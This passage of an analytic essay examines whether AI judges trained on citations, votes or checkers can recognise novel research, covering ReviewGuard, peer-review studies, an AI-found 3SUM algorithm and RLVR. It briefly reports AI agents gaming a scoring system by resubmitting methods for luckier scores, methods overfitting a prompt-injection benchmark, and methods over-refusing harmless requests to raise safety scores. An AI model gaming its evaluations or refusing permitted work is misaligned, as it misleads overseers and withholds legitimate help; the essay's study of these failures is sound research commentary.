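impact(p) = E(c₁) + E(c₂) + E(c₃) + …

where c₁ is the number of citations that paper p receives in its first year, c₂ the number in its second, and so on, and E is the expected value. Any real count has to stop somewhere. Suppose one paper collects 20, 15, 10 and 5 citations in its first four years and none afterwards, while another collects 1, 1, 2, 6, 15, 30 and 50. After two years the first leads by 35 to 2, and after seven the second leads by 105 to 50. The label depends on when somebody counts.

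Citation counts for training papers from the 1990s or 2000s reflect decades in which researchers could change their minds. A paper that drew few citations for ten years and then overtook its rival has the right label, and the judge could in principle learn what such papers have in common. But the counts for papers from 2024 cover only a year or two.

The 2025 papers offer the best protection against the judge having learned the outcomes in training, but Tong and colleagues counted their citations in July 2026, about seven to nineteen months after publication. The 83.1% therefore measures how well the judge predicts quick success. Older papers could test for slow success, but a language model's training data may already include their outcomes. Tong and colleagues list delayed recognition among their limitations and suggest modelling how citations change over time, but they report no separate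 results for papers recognised late.

### Why the judge may prefer crowded topics

Citations to a paper come mostly from later papers on the same topic, so their number depends on how many people work on that topic next. Suppose 100 papers on a topic appear this year, and each of next year's papers cites ten of them. If 100 papers appear next year, this year's get ten citations each on average. If 300 appear, they get thirty each. An average paper in the growing topic then gets more citations than a paper in the steady topic that is cited twice as often as its neighbours, which gets twenty. Growth in a topic gives its average paper an advantage, but size alone doesn't, because in a larger topic more papers share the citations.

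Forecasting citations therefore partly means forecasting which topics other researchers will work on. Pairing papers by subfield doesn't remove this effect, since a subfield such as machine learning contains both growing and shrinking topics. Scientific Thinker's instructions also say it can leave the original paper's topic. In one comparison, it proposed MarketFlow, while the base model proposed a way for financial models to handle incomplete data. Gemini 3 Pro preferred MarketFlow partly for its "trending, scalable methodologies", and GLM-5 for its fit with current research trends.

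This is good advice for a researcher who wants to be cited, but it is less clearly good for a whole field, since the hundredth team on a busy problem may add less than the second team on a neglected one. If many researchers follow the same model's advice, they will also help make its forecasts come true.

Training on pairwise comparisons also works against long shots. Suppose a safe idea will collect 30 citations, while a risky one has a 5% chance of collecting 2,000 and otherwise gets none. The risky idea's expected count is 100, more than three times the safe one's, so it has the greater impact by Tong and colleagues' own definition. But the safe idea wins 95 comparisons out of 100. The judge is rewarded for naming the winner, and the size of the win, a long shot's main advantage, again doesn't count. The judge should therefore choose the safe idea every time, and the risky one would score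 zero in a tournament against seven safe ideas.

Language models may also be starting to replace researchers in choosing what to cite. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models chose which of several real papers to cite, without seeing signs of prestige. Models from different companies shared a single pattern of preferences that was absent among experts choosing from the same papers. Even the best mixture of models left more than half of the excess concentration of citations. The experiment covered one topic and didn't track whether the models' choices appeared in published work. But if researchers let AI draft more of their papers, citation counts will increasingly reflect language models' preferences, and a judge trained on those counts will learn them.

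Tong and colleagues leave recognizing "distinctive and diverse research ideas" to future work. Their tournament does not reward the generator for producing them, because the win rates of eight competing ideas always average one half, whether the ideas differ completely or are eight versions of the same one.

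## Papers that reviewers rejected and later researchers cited

A judge that can recognise good ideas that most raters reject should be able to pick out the few rejected papers that later researchers will use. Two recent studies gave language models roughly this task, using citations as an imperfect measure of later use, and compared them with the reviewers. The significance of the models' results depends partly on how well reviewers do.

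### What three medical journals turned down

Journals rarely let outsiders see the manuscripts they reject. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero obtained 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, most of them without sending them to reviewers. Other journals later published 757 of the rejected manuscripts. According to Phys.org's *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), the three journals had rejected all 14 of the papers that were later cited most, 12 of them without review.

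The journals accepted so few papers that luck alone could explain why they missed all of the top 14. If they had picked their 62 papers at random from the roughly 800 that were eventually published somewhere, they would have picked one of the top 14 on average, with about a one in three chance of picking none. The result suggests that the journals had little ability to spot future successes, but it isn't evidence that they were biased against them.

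Reviewers were better at judging ordinary papers. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014) reports that accepted papers received more citations on average than rejected ones, and that papers rejected after review received more than those rejected without it. Papers with higher reviewer scores also tended to receive more citations, whether they were accepted or rejected. In ecology, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected manuscripts received on average only 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them.

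Some of the famous rejections may also have been reasonable. Siler's team acknowledged that an editor can turn down an excellent paper because it belongs in a specialist journal.

### A reviewer trained on citations

In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find machine learning papers that reviewers rejected and later researchers cited. Several conferences in the field publish their reviews, including those of rejected submissions. The team collected 19,317 papers from 2018 to 2025, of which reviewers had rejected 10,253. They matched 2,365 of the rejected papers to versions published later and kept those for testing.

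ReviewGuard's training had two stages. First, Qwen2-7B, a small open model, learned from 16,861 other papers to imitate reviewers by writing a review and an overall rating from 1 to 10. Then it wrote four reviews of each of 5,567 accepted papers, and training favoured the reviews whose ratings best fitted the paper's later citations. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 kept the model close to its first-stage version. The finished model takes a paper's title, abstract and opening pages as input, but no citation counts.

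The reward in the second stage was

R = 10 − 1.8 · |r − t| + bonus, with t = min(10, c/5)

In the formula, r is the model's rating of the paper, c is the paper's citation count, and t is the rating the paper should have received. The bonus is 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the model rated it 7 or higher, and 0 otherwise. For a paper with 200 citations, c/5 is 40, so t is 10.

Rated 5: 10 − 1.8 × 5 = 1.0

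Rated 8: 10 − 1.8 × 2 + 4 = 10.4

The formula doesn't include the reviewers' opinion, so a high rating for a much-cited paper earns the same reward whether its reviewers liked it or not. But the second stage used only accepted papers, so ReviewGuard was never rewarded for rating a rejected paper highly. The test is demanding because ReviewGuard had to apply what it had learned from accepted papers to rejected ones.

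The formula discourages high ratings for long shots. Suppose papers of a certain kind have a 10% chance of reaching 200 citations and otherwise get 5, for which the right rating is 1. Rating such a paper 10 earns a reward of 14 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails (training raises any reward below 1 to 1), an average of 2.3. Rating it 1 earns 1 if it succeeds and 10 if it fails, an average of 9.1. The high rating has the higher average reward only when the chance of success is above about 41%. A judge meant to find long shots would need a reward that penalized missed successes much more than false alarms.

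### How well the ratings matched later citations

The table shows the rank correlation between ratings and citation counts from December 2025.

| Rejected papers | Number | Reviewers | Imitation model | ReviewGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 most cited | 1,000 | 0.492 | 0.681 | 0.776 |
| From 2024 and 2025 | 355 | 0.405 | 0.617 | 0.673 |
| Made public from July 2024 on | 218 | 0.392 | 0.601 | 0.651 |
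| From 2025 only | 115 | 0.361 | 0.574 | 0.602 |

The headline figures in the first row cover only the 1,000 papers that the team chose by their citations. An editor can't make that selection, because nobody knows during review how often a paper will be cited. On all 2,365 papers, ReviewGuard's correlation fell to 0.612, which Rasool and colleagues attribute to noise among rarely cited papers. This is plausible, because the other 1,365 papers have at most about six citations each, and the difference between two citations and three is largely luck.

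ReviewGuard learned to put papers in a better order, but its ratings stayed far from the targets in the reward formula.

| Papers in the top 1,000 | Average citations | Reviewers | Imitation model | ReviewGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hundred | 214 | 5.32 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Fifth hundred | 15 | 5.25 | 5.72 | 6.08 |
| Last hundred | 6 | 5.06 | 4.98 | 5.37 |

By the formula, most papers in the first hundred should have received a 10 and those in the last hundred about a 1.

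Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. A random fifth of the 2,365 papers should give a correlation near 0.612, but the team reports 0.79 for one such sample. With 473 papers, chance would almost never produce a difference that large. The reviewers' correlation of 0.492 is also odd. If their average ratings typically vary by about a point from paper to paper, that correlation implies a gap of around 1.7 points between the first and last hundred papers, but the actual gap was 0.26. The order of the three columns is the same in every comparison, so it is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

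### Why imitating reviewers beat the reviewers

ReviewGuard had gained about two-thirds of its lead over the reviewers in the top group by the end of the first stage, when it had learned only from reviews. So a model trained to copy raters ranked the papers they had rejected better than the raters did.

One likely reason is that the model learned to imitate reviewers in general, whereas each paper had only a few. A reviewer may have been tired or working outside their field, but such accidents mostly cancel out over thousands of training papers, so the model learns something like the profession's usual standards and applies them consistently. If so, many of the rejected papers it favoured were unlucky with their reviewers, and a different panel might have accepted them. Finding those papers is useful, but it is different from recognising an idea that most of the profession would reject.

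The test also puts reviewers at a disadvantage because it includes only rejected papers, which excludes the good papers that reviewers recognised. The remaining papers had mostly low and similar ratings, which weakens any correlation with citations. The models' ratings did not affect the selection. A fairer comparison would include every submission. For accepted papers, the reviewers' correlation was only 0.18, against 0.427 for ReviewGuard, but those papers' ratings also fall in a narrow range, and ReviewGuard had trained on those papers.

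The second stage helped. Adjusting citations for year and broad research area lowered ReviewGuard's correlation on the top 1,000 only from 0.776 to 0.729, still above the imitation model's 0.648, so the gain doesn't come merely from favouring popular areas. But the adjustment used just five areas, one of which covered all work on language, so a fast-growing topic within that area would keep its advantage.

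Other methods came close. A simple statistical model using the year, conference, topic, abstract and authors' records reached 0.53 on the top 1,000, slightly above the reviewers. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model that the team prompted but did not train, reached 0.748 from titles and abstracts alone, and ReviewGuard reached 0.741 from the same input. So a strong general model may not need citation training to do this well, unless DeepSeek-R1 had memorized which papers became famous.

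### Memory and hindsight

ReviewGuard's best-known success is MMBench, a test for models that handle both images and text. ICLR 2024 rejected the paper after reviewers gave it an average score of 5.25. The imitation model gave it 5.0, citing limited novelty. ReviewGuard gave it 7.7 and described one of its methods as clever, although it listed many of the same weaknesses. The paper later appeared at another conference and has 1,618 citations. ReviewGuard also gave 7.7 to a paper on a method for breaking chatbots' safeguards in twenty queries. Reviewers had rated that paper 4.75, and it now has 1,037 citations.

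ReviewGuard may have recognised examples such as MMBench, which was already well known by mid-2024, when Qwen2's training text ends. Testing on papers first made public after June 2024 guards against this, and on those papers ReviewGuard's correlation was still 0.651, well above the reviewers' 0.392.

But ReviewGuard could have benefited from hindsight even when rating papers it hadn't seen. Its training included accepted papers from as late as 2025, with citations counted that December. It could have learned from them which topics had become widely cited, then rated a rejected 2024 paper highly because it was on one of those topics. The reviewers in 2024 didn't have that information. Rasool and colleagues accept that their later slices don't show how the model would perform with only what was known at submission.

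The later citations also don't prove that a rejection was wrong. Authors often revise a rejected paper before sending it elsewhere, sometimes on the reviewers' advice. The reviewers and ReviewGuard evaluated the original version, but researchers cited the published one. The team didn't compare the two versions systematically, so reviewers may have helped improve some of the "missed" papers.

### A less flattering test

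In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) ran a related test with much weaker results. They prompted open models to review machine-learning papers, without training them on reviews or citations, and checked whether the models' ratings identified "hit" papers, those in the top 1% of their field by citations.

They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen hit above a randomly chosen paper that isn't a hit, with ties counting half. A perfect judge scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

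| Judge | AUC for top-1% papers |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.600 |
| Human reviewers | 0.573 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.526 |

The better model would rank the hit first in 60 of 100 such pairs, and the reviewers would do so in about 57. The difference is small, and the other model was barely better than guessing.

The choice of papers makes even this comparison hard to interpret. Akella and colleagues describe a sample with three groups: hits that reviewers rated highly, hits that they missed, and other papers that they wrongly rated highly. The sample leaves out the unremarkable papers that reviewers correctly marked down, which are by far the largest group in practice.

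A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose reviewers rate 60 of 100 hits and 100 of 1,000 other papers high, and the rest low. Their AUC is 0.75. Without the 900 other papers they rated low, it falls to 0.30, although no rating has changed. The real ratings have more than two levels, so these figures don't apply to them, but the reviewers' actual AUC of 0.573 probably understates their ability.

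Citation training can't fully explain the gap between the two studies. Rasool and colleagues trained on citations and Akella and colleagues didn't, but DeepSeek-R1 did well in the first study without citation training. Reviewers' ratings also correlated with five-year citations much less in Akella and colleagues' sample (0.14, compared with 0.21 for gpt-oss-120b) than in the ReviewGuard test (0.492), so the papers and measures must account for much of the difference. Ranking a thousand papers with anywhere from about six to more than 1,600 citations is easier than telling the top 1% from other papers that impressed reviewers.

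The instructions also differed. ReviewGuard prompted for a forecast of influence over five to ten years, whereas Akella and colleagues asked for an ordinary peer review. Their models gave full papers high ratings, averaging from 7.6 to 9.0 depending on the model, and rated papers about five points too high when reviewers had given them 3 or lower.

Such generous scoring can look like skill. With a threshold of 8 and a hit defined as a paper in the top 10%, Qwen3-Next scored above 0.87 on F1, which combines the share of hits caught with the share of flagged papers that are hits. A judge that called every paper a hit would also score 0.87 if 77% of the sample were hits. Hits are much rarer among the papers an editor rejects.

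### How many false alarms an editor would face

Rasool and colleagues count a rejected paper as influential if it has at least 29 citations. Of the 2,365 test papers, 211 (8.9%) meet that standard. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge flags 80% of the influential papers and 20% of the others.

| | Influential | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 169 | 431 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 42 | 1,723 | 1,765 |
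| All papers | 211 | 2,154 | 2,365 |

Only 169 of the 600 flags (28%) are correct, even though the judge classifies 80% of the papers in each column correctly. False alarms outnumber correct flags because good papers are rare, as in the earlier example of 1,000 rejected ideas. The judge would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 20% to below 8% for half its flags to be correct.

Of the 600 flagged papers, 169 (28%) were influential, three times the share an editor would find by picking papers at random. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to flagged papers. Reading all 600 a second time might be worthwhile, but publishing or funding them all would be a much more expensive way to find the influential ones.

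The odds are probably worse among all rejected papers, because the test includes only those that another venue later accepted. The team found no published match for the remaining 7,888. If none of those became influential, the same judge would be right about 8% of the time. The true figure must be higher, since the team checked 91 of the unmatched papers and found 20 with at least 29 citations, but those 91 weren't a representative sample, so they don't show how much higher.

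ReviewGuard's flags follow a very different pattern from the imaginary judge's. If a rating of 7 or more counts as a flag, ReviewGuard flagged 20 of the 211 influential papers (9.5%), the imitation model flagged nine, and the reviewers flagged three. The reviewers' count is low partly because the test covers only rejected papers, and papers that reviewers rate 7 on average are rarely rejected.

ReviewGuard's reported accuracy on the 1,000 most cited papers was 80.2%, which means 198 mistakes. It missed 191 influential papers and raised only seven false alarms, so about three-quarters of its flags were right. That share leaves out the 1,365 least cited papers, where any flag would be a false alarm. The 80.2% accuracy is only slightly better than the 78.9% a judge would get by never flagging anything.

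Even the count of 20 is in some doubt, because Rasool and colleagues' figures conflict. They report that only 30 of the 211 influential papers got a rating of 6 or more and only 12 got 8 or more. The 200 most cited papers could then average at most about 6.3, but the averages the team gives for them come to 6.4.

In a separate test, the team had each judge rank the 91 unmatched papers and flag its top nine. Three of ReviewGuard's nine were influential, compared with two of the imitation model's and one of the reviewers'. Picking nine at random would find two influential papers on average. When the team adjusted citations for research area and year, ReviewGuard found two. Nine papers per judge are far too few for a firm conclusion, but this test provides no evidence that ReviewGuard's strong correlations make its picks reliable.

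### Predicting before anyone knows

A forward-looking test would remove the advantage of hindsight. Researchers would fix the model, its prompt and its threshold for flagging a paper, using only text and citation counts from before a set date. They would then use the model to rate every new submission to a conference, hide the ratings from editors so that the ratings couldn't influence the outcome, and count citations after a fixed period such as five years. Rasool and colleagues describe a historical version that avoids the wait by retraining a model on information up to a past date and testing it on papers that appeared afterwards, but they leave it for future work.

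*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports a similar test with people in place of a model. Authors who had submitted several papers to ICML 2023, another machine-learning conference, ranked their own submissions. From July 2023 to November 2024, the papers they ranked high collected significantly more citations than those they ranked low, among rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Authors may promote their favourites more, which would increase those papers' citations. They also know things about their work that a reviewer can't easily see, such as which result surprised them or which method other groups have asked to use. A model that reads only the manuscript would also have to predict citations better than these rankings do, and ReviewGuard hasn't yet been compared with them.

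A test that included every submission would give reviewers credit for the weak papers they rejected and show the model's false alarms among papers that nobody published. If the conference sent each rejected paper to a second panel, researchers could separate papers rejected by bad luck from those that most reviewers would reject. A model might do well on papers that the second panel accepts just by applying ordinary standards more consistently. To show that it can recognise good ideas that most reviewers reject, it would have to pick the future successes from the papers that both panels turned down.

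## When a proof or an experiment can overrule the raters

Citations are a slow way to check a rejected idea, and they reflect fashion as well as merit. Some ideas allow a better test, such as a proof. A correct proof holds even if every expert expected the opposite. In October 2026, a proof overturned two of the most trusted beliefs in theoretical computer science.

### Two beliefs about speed

The *3SUM* problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The usual method takes about n² steps, so doubling the list quadruples the work. *All-pairs shortest paths* (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network, such as the towns on a road map. The usual method for n points takes about n³ steps.

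Decades of work had made both methods slightly faster without lowering the exponent. Under the 3SUM hypothesis, no algorithm could solve 3SUM in n^1.99 steps, or in n raised to any other fixed power below 2. The APSP hypothesis was the same claim about APSP for powers below 3.

Researchers used these hypotheses to explain why other problems had resisted improvement. If a faster algorithm for some problem would also give a faster one for 3SUM, then that problem probably had no faster algorithm either. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch published a note he had written about two years earlier. He called both hypotheses widely believed and counted 15 to 20 problems equivalent to each. One of his reasons for believing them was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, though he added that this "is not mathematical evidence".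 Early in 2026, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues still built on the 3SUM hypothesis and described 3SUM as one of the central problems in its field.

A reward model trained on these experts' opinions would probably have given a low score to any claim of a faster algorithm. Decades of failure are some evidence against such a claim, so the low score would have been reasonable, but it would have been wrong.

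### What the proof established

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, the 3SUM figure is only about 1% below n², and the new method has enormous fixed overhead, so it has no immediate practical use. But the hypotheses ruled out any fixed improvement in the exponent, however small, so both are false.

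The proof relies on links between problems that researchers had built to show that the problems were hard. Both 3SUM and APSP can be turned into questions about triangles in a network with three groups of points, one much smaller than the other two. For certain pairs of points, one from each large group, the task is to determine whether some point in the small group is connected to both.

This amounts to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers and reading off selected entries of the result. If the large groups have N points each, the full result has N² entries. Known methods either compute all of them or compute the wanted entries one at a time, which is even slower. The new algorithm starts from a 1982 method that splits the multiplication into a tree of smaller ones. It follows a branch only if a wanted entry depends on it. Because the wanted entries share most of their branches, the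 algorithm can skip enough of the tree to take fewer than N² steps.

The result also gives faster algorithms for the problems equivalent to 3SUM or APSP, including finding the second-shortest route between two places and comparing tree-shaped data such as RNA structures. Other problems, such as deciding whether any three of n points lie on a line, were known only to be at least as hard as 3SUM. The result doesn't give a faster algorithm for these, but it removes the old reason for thinking that none exists.

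### Where the proof came from

An internal Anthropic research model found the algorithm while working on something else. An Anthropic employee had asked it to verify and improve cryptographic methods whose security depends on a related problem being hard. The model found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases, in a single session with 16 million tokens of output and no human input. Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026. They simplified and extended it, and replaced one of the model's steps with known links. An Anthropic model then checked the main results in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules.

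Much less is known about how Anthropic trained the model. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the session but not the training, so their account doesn't show whether the model's ability came from rewards for correct proofs, human preferences, its initial training on text or some mixture. The Lean check, done after the paper was written, confirms the result but isn't evidence that the training included similar checks.

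A third widely held belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, fell the same month. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with n, where 3-SAT is the problem of choosing yes or no for each of n variables to meet a list of conditions that involve three variables each. OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, which a Claude model discovered and Anthropic has also verified in Lean.

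A model can share its field's pessimism about open problems. Claude found a new result about the Riemann zeta function in 2026, but it was sceptical at first and needed encouragement to continue. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned from its training how difficult open problems are. A proof checker can correct this doubt only if the model finishes the proof.

Experts' expectations also still matter for claims that remain unproved. Gasarch suggests replacing the old hypotheses with weaker ones, such as that 3SUM can't be solved in fewer than about n^1.5 steps, at least until AI finds a slightly faster algorithm.

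### Rewards from a checker

Developers can also use checks like these in training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a generator attempts a problem several times and a program marks each attempt, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known solution, running the code or checking a proof. A correct attempt usually scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely, as preference training does with answers to which a reward model gives high scores.

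When raters set the reward, the odd research idea that lost its vote 90 to 10 came up about once in 3.5 billion attempts. If a checker could set the reward instead, scoring that idea 1 and its rival 0, the optimal generator would propose it more than 99.99% of the time with the same β and base model.

The reward also has no typicality bias, because a correct proof earns 1 whether its style is familiar or strange. But among correct proofs, training at best preserves the base model's mix of familiar and strange styles, and mode collapse can make that mix more unbalanced.

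A pass-or-fail check also ignores partial progress. A brilliant proof with one missing step scores 0, the same as nonsense. A human rater might see its promise, so removing raters can hurt unusual ideas that are unfinished.

### New solutions, or better odds of finding old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR helps models find solutions they couldn't reach before or mainly makes them more reliable at finding ones they already could. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue for the second view in *The Invisible Leash*. They start from the premise that a solution with zero probability in the base model can't appear during training, so it can't earn a reward.

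Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities cause much the same difficulty. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem and makes eight attempts per training step, the chance that any of them succeeds is about eight in a million. When all eight fail, the model learns nothing. In theory, the optimal generator could raise that one-in-a-million chance to 99.8% at β = 0.05, but training may never sample the solution it needs to reinforce.

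Wu and colleagues also found that training can stop a model from finding solutions it could find before. A common test counts how many problems a model solves at least once when given many attempts at each. The table shows a made-up example with two problems. Before training, the model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 1%. Afterwards, it solves the first in 95% and never solves the second.

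| | Average share solved with one attempt | Average share solved with 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 47.5% | 50% |

In the experiments, RLVR consistently improved success on the first attempt, so the trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer. With many attempts, though, models generally lost access to more correct solutions than they gained, so the trained model is worse for someone who can make 500 attempts and has a checker to test them.

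Other researchers have reported gains that this account doesn't easily explain. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model invented text operations, then used reinforcement learning to train it to combine two of them. It could then also combine more than two, which it had not practised.

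Part of the disagreement comes from treating each problem separately. A model may have almost no chance of solving a hard problem at first, but learn a useful step on an easier problem and then combine it with other steps to solve the hard one. In that case, its initial chance of solving the hard problem is a poor guide to what training can achieve. This doesn't apply to a solution that needs a step the model never tries on any problem.

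The 3SUM result fits either view. The algorithm combined a 1982 matrix method with known links between problems, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other matrix methods and failed. The base model might already have had a small chance of finding the right combination, or later training might have made it possible. To find out which, someone would have to give the base model the same task and a comparable number of attempts.

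### When experiments choose the winner

Experiments can also replace votes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked together on each problem. Each agent repeatedly read earlier research and results, chose a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour and received a score.

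The score combined three to five safety tests. For each test, the team calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Each method's score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that did very well on two tests but brought no improvement on a third scored zero.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%. But the agents had an advantage in this comparison. They could learn from each result, and their best method was the highest scorer of roughly 150. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing how they performed.

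### Were the winning ideas more novel?

Chen and colleagues also compared the novelty of the 30 human proposals, a matching sample of the agents' typical proposals and the agents' seven winners. Three Claude models, rather than people, judged the novelty. They searched the web for earlier work and gave each idea two scores from 1 to 100, one for how much it differed from published methods and one for how surprising it would be to a researcher who knew those methods.

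The agents' typical proposals followed the literature closely. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference training. The winning methods on these two problems scored about the same for novelty as the human ideas. The team then reran the search and let agents test an idea only if an AI judge scored it above 60 for surprise.

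| Problem | Human idea | Winner without the filter | Winner with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36 | 39 | 64 |
| Power seeking | 41 | 42 | 66 |

The scoring guide describes ideas in the 21–40 range as close variants or obvious combinations of known methods, so the ideas that won without the filter were fairly conventional. Good results on the tests did not require much novelty, at least as these judges measured it.

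The filtered winners scored higher partly because of how they were selected. Agents could resubmit ideas without limit until the filter's judge, Claude Sonnet 5, accepted one, and the same model was one of the three that later scored novelty. Some ideas may have passed because of their wording or a lucky score. All three scoring models also belong to the same family as the agents, so they may share blind spots about what counts as new. A fairer test would have experts in each problem score the ideas without knowing their source.

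The experiments give better evidence about whether the novel methods worked. On the safety tests, the filtered search beat the ordinary one on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking. The team then used Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through difficult conversations. The novel method was much safer on power seeking in this audit but worse on sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model. The team could not have predicted from an AI judge's novelty score which of the two methods would hold up.

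The study also doesn't show that most raters would have rejected any of the methods that succeeded, because nobody asked a panel to predict which ones would. Opinion still partly determined what was tested, since each agent ranked several candidate methods and tested only its favourite. An idea that the agents consistently ranked second would never have been tested. Tests that use few resources reduce this problem by allowing more attempts, but something still has to choose what to try.

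### When the test is only a stand-in

A benchmark is a weaker check than a proof, because a method can raise the score without solving the problem. Chen and colleagues showed this by giving agents a single benchmark to guide their work on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take control of a model. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap on the other by 11.9%.

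On some tests of whether a model resists harmful requests, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests scored far higher than those that didn't. The team had to add separate limits on refusals to exclude these methods. They also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

Physical experiments avoid some of these problems. King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that nature, unlike a business rival or a hacker, isn't trying to deceive anyone. But a scientist can still choose the wrong measurement, and others can ignore the right one, as biologists did with Mendel's pea experiments. An experiment overrules the raters only if people trust it or can repeat it.

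The hardest questions may have no single dependable test. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no AI tries to sabotage the research. This research would ultimately produce an overall estimate of the next system's safety. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to such open-ended work, where flawed human judgement can let errors through.

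### Questions no checker can choose

A checker can establish that an idea works without showing that the question was worth asking. Lean would accept a proof that some arbitrary large number is even, just as it would accept the refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis. The refutation matters because researchers had spent decades connecting 3SUM to other problems they cared about, but the proof's score of 1 doesn't reflect that.

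This becomes a practical problem when a model chooses its own questions. Suppose it can prove a trivial theorem 90% of the time and an important one 1% of the time. If every proof earns a reward of 1, the model should always choose the trivial theorem. To make the important one worth attempting, a developer would have to reward its proof more than 90 times as much, and someone has to set that reward. If raters set it, they may undervalue an unfashionable question just as they would have undervalued an unfashionable answer. King thinks people are still better than AI at identifying questions that are important rather than merely tractable.

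*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that developers can run millions of checks cheaply, while each judgement of an open-ended answer costs more and is less reliable. If so, AI may keep improving fastest at the kinds of innovation where majority opinion matters least.

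Many other innovations have no quick test. A new way of teaching children to read may take years to evaluate, and its results may depend on the school. A new scientific concept can be useful without making any single prediction that an experiment could confirm. A funder has to decide whether to support either one before the evidence arrives, so it can only rely on someone's judgement.

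## What happens when AI judges decide what is published or funded

Funders and journals mostly rely on panels of experts to decide what to fund or publish. These panels turn down good ideas too, so an imperfect AI judge could still be an improvement, depending on which ideas each would reject.

### How panels score novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment within a grant competition at an American medical school. Scientists submitted 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases, competing for $2,500 prizes and a better chance of winning a later grant. The team recruited 142 of the school's researchers as reviewers and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each. Reviewers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or what the other reviewers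 thought.

To measure novelty, a librarian tagged the proposals with standard medical keywords, and the team calculated what share of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The main estimate in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* is that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel, other things being equal. This estimate uses only the 689 scores for proposals from inside the school, because the team needed details of the authors' earlier publications. It also fits a straight line to a curved pattern, in which scores rose with novelty among the more conventional proposals and the penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth.

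Boudreau and colleagues say they can't rule out that those proposals really were less promising. But they argue against the idea that reviewers were protecting their own interests, and think reviewers more likely misread ideas that didn't fit what they already knew.

### What becomes of novel papers

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, tracked 661,643 articles from 2001 over 15 years. They counted an article as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs of journals from distant fields. Only 11% of articles had such a pair. The researchers called the top 1% in each field highly novel and compared them with articles that had no new pair, controlling for factors such as field and team size.

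Highly novel articles had 57% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% in their field. If an ordinary article has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has a chance of about 1.6%. Highly novel articles also had 15% higher odds of being in the least cited tenth rather than the middle, and the spread of their citations was 18% wider.

When Wang and colleagues counted only the first year or two of citations, highly novel articles were less likely than others to be in the top 1% by citations, but from the fourth year they were more likely. This supports the earlier concern about judges trained on recent citations. The novel articles' success also came mainly from other fields. In their own field, they were less likely to be top-cited for the first seven years and never gained a clear advantage. This also raises concern about panels, since reviewers usually come from the author's own field.

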